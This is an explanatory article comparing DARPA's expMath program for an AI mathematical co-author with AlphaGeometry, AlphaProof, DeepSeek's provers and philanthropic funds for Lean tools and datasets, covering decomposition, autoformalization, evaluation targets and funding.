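# DARPA's expMath and the other AI-for-mathematics efforts of 2024–2025: aims compared

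## What expMath is and what DARPA asks of it

Exponentiating Mathematics, or expMath, is a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk technology. It pays university teams to build an AI "co-author" for research mathematicians, software that proposes useful steps towards a theorem, proves them and explains the proofs in ordinary mathematical language. DARPA invited proposals in 2025, and work began in March 2026 and is planned to last three years. Several other AI-for-mathematics efforts from about the same time had different aims. Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained programs to solve hard problems. The AI for Math Fund pays for open tools, the AIMO Prize rewards open models, and FrontierMath is a collection of problems for measuring what models can do.

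### Lemmas, proof assistants and translation

Mathematicians seldom prove a theorem in one stroke. They first prove smaller statements, known as lemmas, and assemble the theorem from these. Take Euclid's theorem that for every whole number *n* there is a prime larger than *n*. Two lemmas are enough:

1. Every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor.
2. No number greater than 1 divides two consecutive whole numbers.

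Let *N* be the product of all the numbers from 1 to *n*. By the first lemma, *N* + 1 has a prime factor *p*. If *p* were no larger than *n*, it would divide *N* as well, and the second lemma rules that out. So *p* is larger than *n*.

Decomposition means finding a set of lemmas that together would prove a given theorem. This is easy for Euclid's theorem, but in research it can be most of the work. The first lemma is also useful well beyond Euclid's theorem, because factoring numbers into primes starts from it. DARPA calls a lemma or definition an "abstraction" if it is general enough to be reused in this way. The agency also uses "lemma" broadly, to include propositions and definitions.

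A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof in a formal language. Most of the efforts in this field use one named Lean, whose main shared library, Mathlib, supplies definitions and theorems for new proofs to draw on. In Lean the first lemma looks like this:

```
∀ m : ℕ, 1 < m → ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p ∣ m
```

In words, every natural number *m* greater than 1 is divisible by some prime *p*. Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language such as Lean, and informalization is the translation of a formal proof back into readable mathematics. Errors in autoformalization can be hard to spot. If the translation has `m < 1` instead of `1 < m`, Lean will still accept a proof of the wrong lemma, because the only natural number below 1 is 0 and every prime divides 0. A checked proof establishes a formal result under stated assumptions,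 as the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) puts it, but whether that result matches the intended mathematics needs separate evidence.

Proof assistants are also useful for training AI models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts and its developers adjust it towards those that succeed. A proof assistant can check each attempt quickly and strictly. Much of this work has drawn on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for school students, marked out of 42.

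### Why DARPA calls mathematics slow

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers consider expMath to use artificial intelligence (AI) for fundamentally reshaping mathematics* reported the first public notice of the program in February 2025, and the formal solicitation, DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), followed on 30 April. In it, DARPA argues that mathematics is the source of the most transformative technologies and that it advances slowly for two main reasons. Mathematicians find useful lemmas by hand, using knowledge and experience to choose candidates to try. Then they have to prove the candidates, which is also slow, and a supposed proof may have a gap. DARPA hypothesizes that automating abstraction would raise the rate of progress "by orders of magnitude". It accuses the technology industry of avoiding the problem of abstraction in favor of purely statistical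 methods.

An early notice, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA introduces expMath program*, gave two examples of decomposition by hand. Both were large collaborations to put mathematics into Lean. One covered the prime number theorem and related results, and the other covered the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns the structure of sets under addition. The participants used Blueprint, a tool for organizing a proof and its Lean code, but had to supply the pieces themselves. The notice also said that autoformalization had not yet reached the level of graduate textbook problems. By February 2026, however, autoformalization had completed the prime number theorem project, according to *Autoformalization and the future of math and science* (Shafto, 2026), a set of slides by Patrick Shafto, the DARPA program manager who runs expMath. Shafto added that the year's progress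 had still relied on people to check and correct translations and to spell out proofs by hand.

The solicitation gives no measured rate of progress for mathematics, only examples. The best known is Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem, which had a gap that took more than a year to repair. Lean would have exposed the gap early, but the repair required new mathematical reasoning, which a faster checker would not have provided. The example therefore supports DARPA's case only in part unless the program's other half, which proposes lemmas, is also counted. In a later announcement, *Math + AI = Tomorrow's breakthroughs* (2025), DARPA put some of the blame for slow progress on mathematicians' habits of working alone or in small groups, using chalkboards, and publishing in journals.

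Some mathematicians would dispute what "progress" means here. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University adopts the view of the Fields medalist William Thurston that mathematicians' progress does not come in units of theorems. Collas regards theorems and proofs as a residue of mathematics, and human understanding, which each new reader has to rebuild, as its product. If so, a machine that produces lemmas a hundred times faster may barely change the field's real pace, because people still need years to read a correct proof, place it among other results and teach it. Collas describes expMath in a friendly footnote, and he does not rule out machines that choose their own definitions.

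DARPA is closer to this view than its talk of speed suggests. According to the solicitation, "improved understanding, not mere technical correctness" drives mathematics forward. In his slides, Shafto dismissed most AI mathematics to date as "hammer and chisel" work. The phrase comes from Alexander Grothendieck, who compared a hard problem to a nut that one can either crack by force or soften in water until it opens. Softening the nut corresponds to developing the general theory around a problem until it can be solved. The two sides mostly agree about what is valuable but dispute whether automating lemmas can speed it up, and the program's measurements provide only indirect evidence on that question.

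### Was other AI work only at olympiad level?

DARPA distinguished expMath from current efforts by stating that they aimed at the level of the IMO rather than at professional mathematics. It cites four papers from 2022 and 2023 for this: the papers on MathPrompter and WizardMath, a study of GPT-4 on challenging problems, and a paper by Lewkowycz and colleagues on quantitative reasoning. These are an odd choice because they deal mainly with school or undergraduate exercises that have an answer to compute, while an IMO problem is much harder and usually calls for a proof. On this evidence, DARPA overstated how advanced the models were.

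Other citations in the same document weigh against the claim. DARPA lists a 2021 *Nature* paper by Davies and colleagues, in which machine learning guided mathematicians' intuition, and two related papers, one about knots and one about Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, from a highly specialized part of algebra. All of this is professional mathematics, and DARPA instead objects that the approaches were "exceptionally manual" and so would not scale. The document does cite one real olympiad system, Google's AlphaGeometry. It would be more defensible to claim that before 2025 the systems working on their own mostly did school and contest problems, while those that contributed to research depended heavily on mathematicians. That gap is still worth a program, but it is narrower than the one DARPA described.

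### What the teams must build

The solicitation divides the work into two technical areas. TA1 teams build the AI and TA2 teams evaluate it, and no organization may work in both.

A TA1 system has to decompose theorems and translate mathematics between natural and formal language. Given a theorem, it should propose lemmas that would prove it, either adapting known ones or formulating new ones that others can reuse. It should then write them in Lean or a similar language, prove them there and return the proofs in natural language. The mathematician would discuss proof strategies with it in ordinary terms and never need to read the formal code. DARPA leaves the method open but suggests, among other methods, program synthesis, in which the AI writes programs that carry out the task, and curriculum learning, in which a model trains on problems of rising difficulty.

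Shafto lists four obstacles to translating between informal and formal mathematics: checking that the formal statement means the same as the informal one, filling in what the informal version leaves out, checking that the formal proof proves its claim, and turning code back into something people can use. As an example of the second, he says the formal version of a single theorem took 39 definitions and lemmas, while the entire published paper contained 19. A proof assistant needs the details that authors omit because any expert can supply them. When translating back, an informalizer has to select which of the 39 a reader would want to see.

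### The missing-lemma test

TA2's central idea is that evaluators remove one or more lemmas from a research paper and the system must fill the gaps. It must posit each missing lemma "or equivalent", formalize it, prove it and state the proof in natural language. For example, the evaluators might delete the first lemma from the proof of Euclid's theorem and leave the rest. A successful system would find that the proof uses a prime factor of *N* + 1 without showing that one exists, and would supply the missing statement.

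The words "or equivalent" are hard to define for this test. Logicians count two statements as equivalent when each implies the other, which is trivially true of any two statements that already have proofs. So a TA2 team cannot just use Lean to check that the system's lemma is equivalent to the original. Checking that the lemma implies the theorem is not enough either, since a system could pass by proposing the theorem itself. The evaluators need a stricter standard, for example that the rest of the paper's argument still works, with little added effort, once the new lemma is in place.

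The test also gives the system a good deal of help, because the paper already supplies the result to be proved, the notation, and where and how the lemma will be used. A system could excel at replacing a single deleted lemma while remaining poor at breaking up a bare theorem, though deleting several at once makes the task more like real decomposition. The basic test also does not reward generality. A narrow lemma that fills the gap would count, although DARPA says it wants reusable abstractions. The agency encourages TA2 teams to elaborate on the scheme, so they have room to address this.

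Evaluations are to cover diverse areas and several levels of expertise, from introductory graduate textbooks to current research papers. DARPA singles out three subfields and attaches a famous problem to each:

- partial differential equations, with the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow;
- number theory, with the Riemann hypothesis on the distribution of primes;
- computational complexity, with the question whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly.

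DARPA uses the three problems, all open when it wrote the solicitation, to mark out areas from which to draw test material. No team has to solve any of them. Some of the suggested textbooks are decades old, and a large language model has very probably seen them or their contents, so DARPA requires TA2 teams to plan for lemmas outside the training data. Papers newer than the model are the obvious source. Even then, the evaluators will not know in advance what they are measuring. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on a team then applying for a grant, told the New York Times in June 2025 that nobody yet had an intuition for which problems would be hard or easy. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can A.I. quicken the pace of math discovery?* reproduces his remarks.

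### Ninety percent, a hundred times faster

DARPA's targets for TA1 systems are to correctly predict and prove lemmas in 90% of evaluation problems and to solve problems 100 times faster than a graduate student working by hand.

Suppose a TA2 team prepares 50 test items. To reach the first target, a system must predict and prove the missing lemma in 45 of them. If a graduate student needs 50 hours for a set of lemmas, the system must finish the same set within 30 minutes to reach the second target.

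The same invented numbers illustrate the goal for TA2, which DARPA defines as "precision of estimation per unit of resource". A good TA2 method estimates a system's true success rate tightly with few resources. If a system scores 45 out of 50, the usual 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 79% to 96%, so a system well short of the target could get the same score. With 200 items and the same 90% score, the interval shrinks to between 85% and 93%, but people with advanced training have to prepare four times as many items.

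The speed target depends on its baseline. DARPA compares the AI with solutions "as repeated by a graduate student", which suggests a student reconstructing known mathematics, and that takes far less time than discovering it did. Proving lemmas 100 times faster also would not make mathematics as a whole 100 times faster. If lemmas take 80% of a research project's time (another invented figure) and the AI does that part a hundred times faster, the project finishes a little under five times faster, because the other 20% takes as long as before. Even a tenfold gain would require lemmas to account for about 91% of the work. DARPA's "orders of magnitude" therefore assumes either that mathematicians spend nearly all their time finding and proving lemmas, or that abstractions good enough for reuse would shorten later projects too. The second assumption is more interesting, but neither target measures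 it.

Evaluations take place every six months over a single 36-month period, and TA1 teams hand over their software about a month before each one. DARPA told applicants to budget from 1 January 2026.

### Pure mathematics, open code and national security

DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) narrows the program further, to pure, proof-based mathematics. DARPA told one applicant that software verification would not count in the evaluations. TA1 teams find their own training data and may build on any family of AI models. DARPA planned no "down-select", the usual defense practice of dropping weaker teams partway through a program.

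Although expMath aims to develop an AI co-author, its evaluations focus on fully automated systems. When an applicant asked about research on how mathematicians and AI work together, DARPA replied, "We are not studying collaborative dynamics." Human subjects, who must be at least at the level of graduate students in mathematics, take part only to establish that the AI is faster than people. The reason is practical, since an automated test is cheaper to repeat every six months and does not confuse the skill of the software with the skill of its user. But a system could meet both targets and still be frustrating to work with, producing correct lemmas that its human partner cannot follow or did not want. UC Irvine's TA2 award seems to go further than the FAQ. According to FirstIgnite's *UC Irvine & USC Secure $2.6M DARPA Grant for AI in Math* (2026), it will measure how well AI helps mathematicians.

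DARPA encourages openness but does not require it. The solicitation favors public repositories on sites like GitHub and liberal licenses such as Apache and MIT, which let anyone reuse and alter the code. DARPA also judges proposals partly on their intellectual property terms. Teams must sign agreements to share information with one another. DARPA expected the work to be unclassified and did not anticipate restrictions on publishing fundamental research.

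DARPA justifies expMath by the need to preserve American technological leadership and by a list of hard problems with mathematics at their core. The list includes faster ways to factor semiprimes (products of two primes, on which widely used encryption depends), better climate models, quantum computing and theoretical models of cybersecurity. DARPA adds in a footnote that mathematics "arguably won World War II" through the atomic bomb, jet propulsion and the breaking of the Enigma cipher. Yet the program's FAQ excludes applications. DARPA is betting that general progress in pure mathematics will eventually help with the problems on its list, and it is content for other countries to read the results.

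### The teams and their money

DARPA selected 13 teams on 21 March 2026, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI for Math* (2026). DARPA's program page, *expMath*, dates the kickoff meeting in Arlington, Virginia, to the same month. Eleven of the teams belong to TA1: Caltech, Carnegie Mellon, Harvard, Johns Hopkins, MIT, New York University (NYU), Princeton, Stanford, UC Berkeley, UCLA and Maryland. The other two, Cornell and UC Irvine, belong to TA2. Companies that build mathematical AI, including Harmonic, Axiom and Math Inc., presented at the kickoff, but none is on the list of teams. DARPA has since changed "AI" to "SI", for "super intelligence", throughout its description of the program.

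UCLA's project, ALPHA, receives $5 million over three years. The computer scientist Wei Wang leads the team, which includes the Fields medalist Terence Tao. The project follows the solicitation closely, including its three subfields, and the team promises an open-source platform that works with Lean and Isabelle, another proof assistant. Tao comments in UCLA Mathematics' *UCLA Research Team Signs $5M Contract with DARPA for AI Research* that automatically decomposing and formalizing large numbers of proofs could open up many new ways of using the mathematical literature.

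The University of Maryland leads GENIUS with partners from MIT, which also has its own team. The award is $2.6 million, according to Maryland Today's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI*. Mohammad Hajiaghayi, the principal investigator, wants to record what published papers leave out, including failed attempts and how experts chose to split a problem, and to train models on that record. Of the three projects described here, GENIUS addresses decomposition most directly. Its premise is that finished proofs are poor teaching material because they don't show how mathematicians found them.

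NYU has concentrated on translation. Its VIDA Center (2026) announced the award on 24 April without giving an amount. The team plans to automate translation between Lean and LaTeX, the typesetting system in which mathematicians write their papers. NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics* estimates that formalizing one page by hand can take an expert from a day to several weeks. The team also intends the assistants to learn how individual mathematicians write and reason. In November 2026 it released *Lea* (2026), a paper on software that lets mathematicians control the formalization.

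DARPA gave applicants no budget figure, and as of late November 2026 its program page lists no total. The UCLA, Maryland and UC Irvine awards add up to $10.2 million. If the other ten awards fall within the same range, the whole program would cost between $36 million and $60 million, though three awards are a weak basis for an estimate. The page also has no evaluation results. With a March start and a test every six months, the first round would have been due around September 2026.

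## AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and DeepSeek-Prover: training machines to solve hard problems

Google DeepMind and DeepSeek set out to build programs that solve hard problems, and deferred the question of what working mathematicians need. They relied on reinforcement learning, which takes millions of attempts, each of which must be judged. Lean can judge attempts at proofs automatically, much as the rules of chess determine who won a game, so the amount of training depends on computing power rather than the supply of mathematicians.

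*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which applies this idea and is modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. The paper treats contest problems as a standard measure of progress and research mathematics as the next step. On this view, one can build a strong general prover first and apply it to research later.

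### AlphaGeometry: adding points to a diagram

DeepMind's first success, in January 2024, was limited to plane geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine applies fixed rules of deduction to the known facts until nothing new follows. If this doesn't solve the problem, the language model adds a point to the diagram and the engine tries again.

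Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle *ABC* with *AB* = *AC* has equal angles at *B* and *C*:

1. The engine deduces what it can from *AB* = *AC* and does not reach the goal.
2. The language model proposes a new point *D*, the midpoint of *BC*.
3. The engine runs again. Triangles *ABD* and *ACD* now have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at *B* and *C* are equal.

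Step 2 is the difficult one, because there are infinitely many points to choose from and the rules of deduction don't indicate which would help. AlphaGeometry's solution to one problem from the 2015 IMO needed three such points.

A model could learn from examples which points to add, but very few geometry proofs were machine-readable, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. They sampled nearly a billion random sets of premises, used the engine to deduce what followed from each, and traced every conclusion back to the premises it needed. Some proofs used points that weren't needed to state the conclusion. The team moved these points from the problem into the proof, so each such proof became an example of adding a useful point. They produced more than 100 million different theorems, and about 9% of the proofs contained added points.

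AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 IMO geometry problems from 2000 onwards, a set limited to problems its specialized language could express. Its deduction engine alone solved 14, or 18 with hand-written rules for adding points to the diagram. The best earlier program solved 10.

It is less clear how much the language model contributed to this result. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random also solves 25 of the 30 problems, and that a better set of hand-written rules solves 28. Fast deduction and many tries may therefore account for much of the score. Still, when Trinh and colleagues cut the search to less than 2% of its usual size, AlphaGeometry solved 21, seven more than the deduction engine alone. The model's guesses were evidently good, even if a larger random search could have found points that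 worked just as well.

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, tested the next version on every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, formalized as 50 problems. It solved 42, compared with 27 for the original and 40.9 for an average gold medalist. They extended the formal language to cover moving points and linear equations between angles or distances, which raised the share of problems it could express from 66% to 88%. They also made the symbolic engine about 300 times faster by rewriting it, trained a stronger language model and let parallel searches share proved facts. Of the eight unsolved problems, six involve inequalities or a variable number of points, which the language cannot express. The other two require advanced techniques, such as inversion, that the engine lacks.

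### AlphaProof: learning from Lean

DeepMind built AlphaProof for algebra, number theory and combinatorics. It works in Lean, where users usually build a proof from commands called tactics, each of which changes the current goal or splits it into parts. AlphaProof's neural network takes the current goal as input, suggests promising tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and concentrates on the branches that look best. If a tactic splits the goal, the search has to prove every part, and it favors the part that seems hardest.

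Hubert and colleagues first trained the network on code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so they fine-tuned a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, to autoformalize about a million problems. It produced several versions of each problem, for a total of about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and the team trained the network on the proofs and disproofs it found.

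The translations were often wrong. Shortly before the 2024 olympiad, the translator got 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems right at the first attempt. These errors matter little for training, because a mistranslated lemma, such as the one about prime factors with `m < 1` in place of `1 < m`, is still a precise statement for AlphaProof to prove or disprove. But a mathematician who wants a proof of her own theorem needs it to be translated faithfully, so expMath makes this part of the task.

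For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training after receiving them. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of an olympiad problem, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. A copy of the network then trains on these and the original until it finds a proof or runs out of time. For example, if the problem were to prove that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*, the variants might include the same claim for even *n* only, or the claim that *n*⁵ − *n* is divisible by 30.

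Training AlphaProof on variants of each problem takes a lot of computing. Hubert and colleagues tested the system on 258 past IMO problems outside geometry. With 12 hours per problem on one of Google's AI chips, it solved 43.7%. With training on variants, which took an average of 500 chip-days per problem, it solved 58.3%, a gain of about 15 percentage points for a thousand times the computing. It solved roughly three quarters of the algebra and number theory problems but only a fifth of the combinatorics problems. Preparing the 80 million statements and training on them had already taken about 180,000 chip-days, and the team concedes that most academic groups could not afford anything similar.

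### The 2024 olympiad

In July 2024 DeepMind tested AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 on that year's IMO problems. Together they solved four of the six and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants had solved. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that chose the problems, marked the solutions under the official rules.

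The machines had advantages that no contestant has. AlphaProof trained for two to three days on each problem it solved, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours for all six. Experts also translated the problems into formal language by hand, and one of the combinatorics problems took them more than a day. The extra time may have helped AlphaProof's score, but the hand translation probably did not, because in a side experiment DeepMind's automatic translator correctly formalized the same three problems that AlphaProof solved.

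Several problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as finding all the functions with a certain property. For each of these, Gemini, a general language model, proposed 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof ruled out the wrong ones by disproving them. In a quick pass, it eliminated at least 98% of the wrong candidates on two of the problems it solved, but only 7% on the hardest.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and its subgoals

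DeepSeek gave a general model a larger role. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) observe that such models can plan a proof and write its main steps in Lean, but struggle to complete the Lean proof. They therefore had DeepSeek-V3, the company's general model, plan the proofs and a much smaller prover fill in the details.

For the claim about *n*³ − *n*, the plan might look like this:

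```
example (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n^3 - n := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
  omega
```

Each `have` line states a subgoal, and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The last line calls a standard tactic for whole-number arithmetic, which proves that a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6. The small prover has to replace each `sorry` with a proof. It could use the fact that *n*³ − *n* equals (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1), a product of three consecutive numbers, of which at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. Once both placeholders are replaced, the proof is complete.

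Ren and colleagues collected theorems that the small prover could not prove whole but whose subgoals it could prove separately. They joined the subgoal proofs and attached DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, which gave them hundreds of worked examples of planning followed by proof. They used these examples in training a large model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 otherwise. Because the model's proofs often departed from its plans, the team at first also penalized proofs that left out planned subgoals. The subgoals, which were easier than the full theorems, also served as practice problems.

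In April 2025 DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection drawn mostly from school contests, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. On PutnamBench, which draws on the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, it solved 49 of 658 problems. Both were the best published scores at the time. AlphaProof later solved 56.1% of the PutnamBench problems that Hubert and colleagues used for testing, compared with 5.3% for DeepSeek's model, but it used a huge amount of computation. DeepSeek released its model openly, a practice the AIMO Prize rewards.

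Splitting a theorem this way is decomposition in expMath's sense, but `h2` and `h3` are of little use once the proof is finished. A mathematician might instead prove that one of any *k* consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of *k*. This lemma, a small example of what DARPA calls an abstraction, yields both subgoals when combined with the factorization and also applies to products of four or five consecutive numbers.

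Nothing in the training encourages the prover to look for the general lemma. DeepSeek's reward is the same for any complete proof, and AlphaProof loses a point for each tactic it uses, which favors the shortest route to the current goal. The general lemma would help only with later theorems, and the system treats each of those as a separate problem. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that contest problems draw on "a known fixed library of mathematical concepts", while research also requires theory building, which keeps adding concepts to the library.

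### Gold medals in ordinary language

A year after AlphaProof's silver, AI models reached gold without Lean. At the 2025 IMO, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. GDN Online describes both as general-purpose reasoning models working in natural language. Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and the IMO certified its result. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model wrote its proofs within the contest's time limits and that OpenAI had former IMO medalists grade them. IMO president Gregor Dolinar said graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow, as quoted in Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*.

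Without Lean, developers need another way to tell a model which of its proofs are good. DeepSeek published one in November 2025, in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Shao, Luo and colleagues object to the usual practice of rewarding correct final answers, because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and a problem that asks for a proof may have no number to check. They trained a language model, the verifier, to grade written proofs. Human experts scored sample proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor faults and 0 for fundamentally flawed, and the verifier learned to predict those scores. The verifier could still predict the right score while inventing faults, so the team trained another model to check that the faults were real.

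The prover then learned to write a proof and grade it accurately. The reward gives proof quality a weight of 0.76 and self-assessment quality a weight of 0.24. A perfect proof that the prover grades as perfect scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the prover accurately identifies its faults, and 0 if it grades the proof as perfect. The prover therefore scores higher by finding its own mistakes, and higher still by fixing them before submitting the proof.

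For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 started with 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. DeepSeek's experts graded the final proofs. The most difficult olympiad problems remained a challenge.

This method keeps the developers' original idea of training the model on automatic feedback on its attempts, but the feedback is less certain. A verifier built on the same technology as the prover may miss the same errors, and a subtle error that Lean would have caught could pass all 64 checks. On the other hand, nobody has to translate the problem, and the proof is written in the language mathematicians read. This avoids both translations that expMath wants to automate, but it also loses the guarantee of correctness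 that was the reason for translating.

### The provers in late 2026

Contest problems no longer separate the best provers. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, and that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. All three work in Lean. Only a year or so earlier, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had set a record by solving 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems.

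AlphaProof is now one component of AlphaProof Nexus, a larger system that DeepMind described in *Science* in October 2026. In the full version, which *OEIS Open* (2026) explains, Gemini agents write proof sketches in Lean that contain gaps, much like the plan for *n*³ − *n*. They revise the sketches in response to Lean's error messages and can hand individual gaps to AlphaProof. Other Gemini agents rank the sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the search builds mainly on the higher-ranked ones. The division of labor resembles DeepSeek's, with a general model planning and a specialist filling in the details.

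DeepMind tried Nexus on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved nine, including two that had been open for more than 50 years. It also settled 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. These figures come from *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese news report on the *Science* paper. The success rates, about 3% and 9%, are low, but these were research questions nobody was known to have answered, so the developers' plan to start with contests and move on to research has worked at least this far.

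Zhang also reports that the most basic version of the agent, which relied mainly on a commercial language model and Lean, solved the same nine Erdős problems, though it needed more computing on the harder ones. AlphaProof and the other added components therefore reduced the computing required but were not essential to any of the nine solutions. Other groups have since left such components out. The agent in *OEIS Open* has just three tools: a command line, a text editor and a display of its remaining budget. General models have also proved Erdős problems in ordinary language, with the proofs formalized afterwards. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives the example of GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, though the problems were mostly easy.

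DeepMind now also uses the AlphaProof name for software verification. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in November that AlphaProof Code agents had written more than three million lines of Lean proof verifying the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. expMath's evaluations exclude this kind of work, but it suits provers trained to prove one goal at a time. Signal's users need the proofs to be correct, whether or not any of the lemmas are worth reading or reusing.

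## The AI for Math Fund, the AIMO Prize and FrontierMath: tools, open models and measurement

AlphaProof's training drew on Mathlib, a library written largely by volunteers. Developers of provers depend on shared resources like this one, and they need outside tests to show what their systems can do. The organizers of the AI for Math Fund, the AIMO Prize and FrontierMath provide such resources and tests but do not build provers.

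### Tools that no single lab would build

Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs funds for donors, and the trading firm XTX Markets launched the AI for Math Fund in December 2024 with $9.2 million from XTX. They invited proposals in four categories: production-grade software, datasets, field building (such as textbooks and courses) and high-risk ideas. The fund received 280 applications, and the University of Cambridge reports that XTX raised its contribution to $18 million because so many were good. The fund chose 29 projects, giving each up to $1 million over up to two years. The average grant is about $620,000, an eighth of what DARPA is paying UCLA.

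According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, the fund supports work that matters to the field but that "no one academic or industry lab has the incentive" to do. Economists would call the products public goods. A company that improves Mathlib pays the whole cost, while its competitors train on the result for free. University mathematicians also lack a strong incentive, since hiring committees tend to give more credit for a new theorem than for a year of maintaining software.

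One grant funds a project to connect Mathlib to the L-Functions and Modular Forms Database (LMFDB), an online encyclopedia of number theory. Mathlib has roughly a hundred thousand results and the LMFDB more than a billion, most of them computed facts about particular objects. MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery* explains how David Roe and Andrew Sutherland of MIT, with Chris Birkbeck of the University of East Anglia, plan to write formal definitions for the database's entries and make its facts available in Lean as assertions without formal proofs. A person or an AI can then search these facts for useful ones and formalize only those that the finished proof needs. Until those facts are formalized, the proof depends on the database being right.

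Sutherland's example comes from Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, which relies at one point on the fact that a particular curve has only finitely many rational points, none of which corresponds to a certain kind of elliptic curve. Computer algebra systems verify this easily, but nobody could realistically do it with pencil and paper, and it isn't necessarily easy to formalize. Another of the fund's grants addresses the same difficulty. Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* describes a project to link Lean with Macaulay2, a computer algebra system, so that Lean users can call its algorithms in the middle of a proof.

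Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a grant to build a dataset for which his team is formalizing the statements, but not the proofs, of hundreds of theorems from recent journals, as Jasutan explains in *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*. The statements are useful even without proofs. To write one in Lean, the team has to define any research concepts it needs that Mathlib lacks, and developers can compare a carefully written statement with an autoformalizer's output to catch errors such as `1 < m` becoming `m < 1`. Jasutan's article also describes current proof technology as limited to school-level mathematics, which is no longer true. If models learn to write such statements reliably before the project ends, the dataset's lasting value will be that experts checked it.

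Some of this work overlaps with expMath. EPFL's *Advancing Mathematics with AI* (2025) announced a grant for open-source tools that translate whole research papers into Lean, which is close to what DARPA asks of its TA1 teams. Companies also work on autoformalization, so the claim that nobody else would do the work is weaker here than for the LMFDB bridge. The claim is strongest for maintenance, because volunteers can't review new contributions to Mathlib fast enough. The Mathlib Initiative, a separate project at Renaissance Philanthropy, hires professional reviewers to help. XTX's founder, Alex Gerko, gave $10 million in 2025 to the initiative and to a new interface for Lean.

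Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) announced a second round in March 2026, with $10.5 million for grants and $3 million for micro-grants and other field building. That brought the fund to $31.5 million, and it was due to choose the new projects in August. XTX has also continued to give outside the fund, granting £5 million in October for a laboratory led by Buzzard that will produce Lean-verified results and free interactive tools for understanding proofs, according to Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026).

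Mathematicians outside the fund have since asked for much the same things. Thirty-two of them met at Harvard in October 2026, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends connected, curated repositories and reusable formal libraries, with subject experts in charge of building and maintaining them. It also recommends that universities change what they reward, because a fund that pays for two years of work on a library can't make that work count towards tenure.

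### A prize for open models

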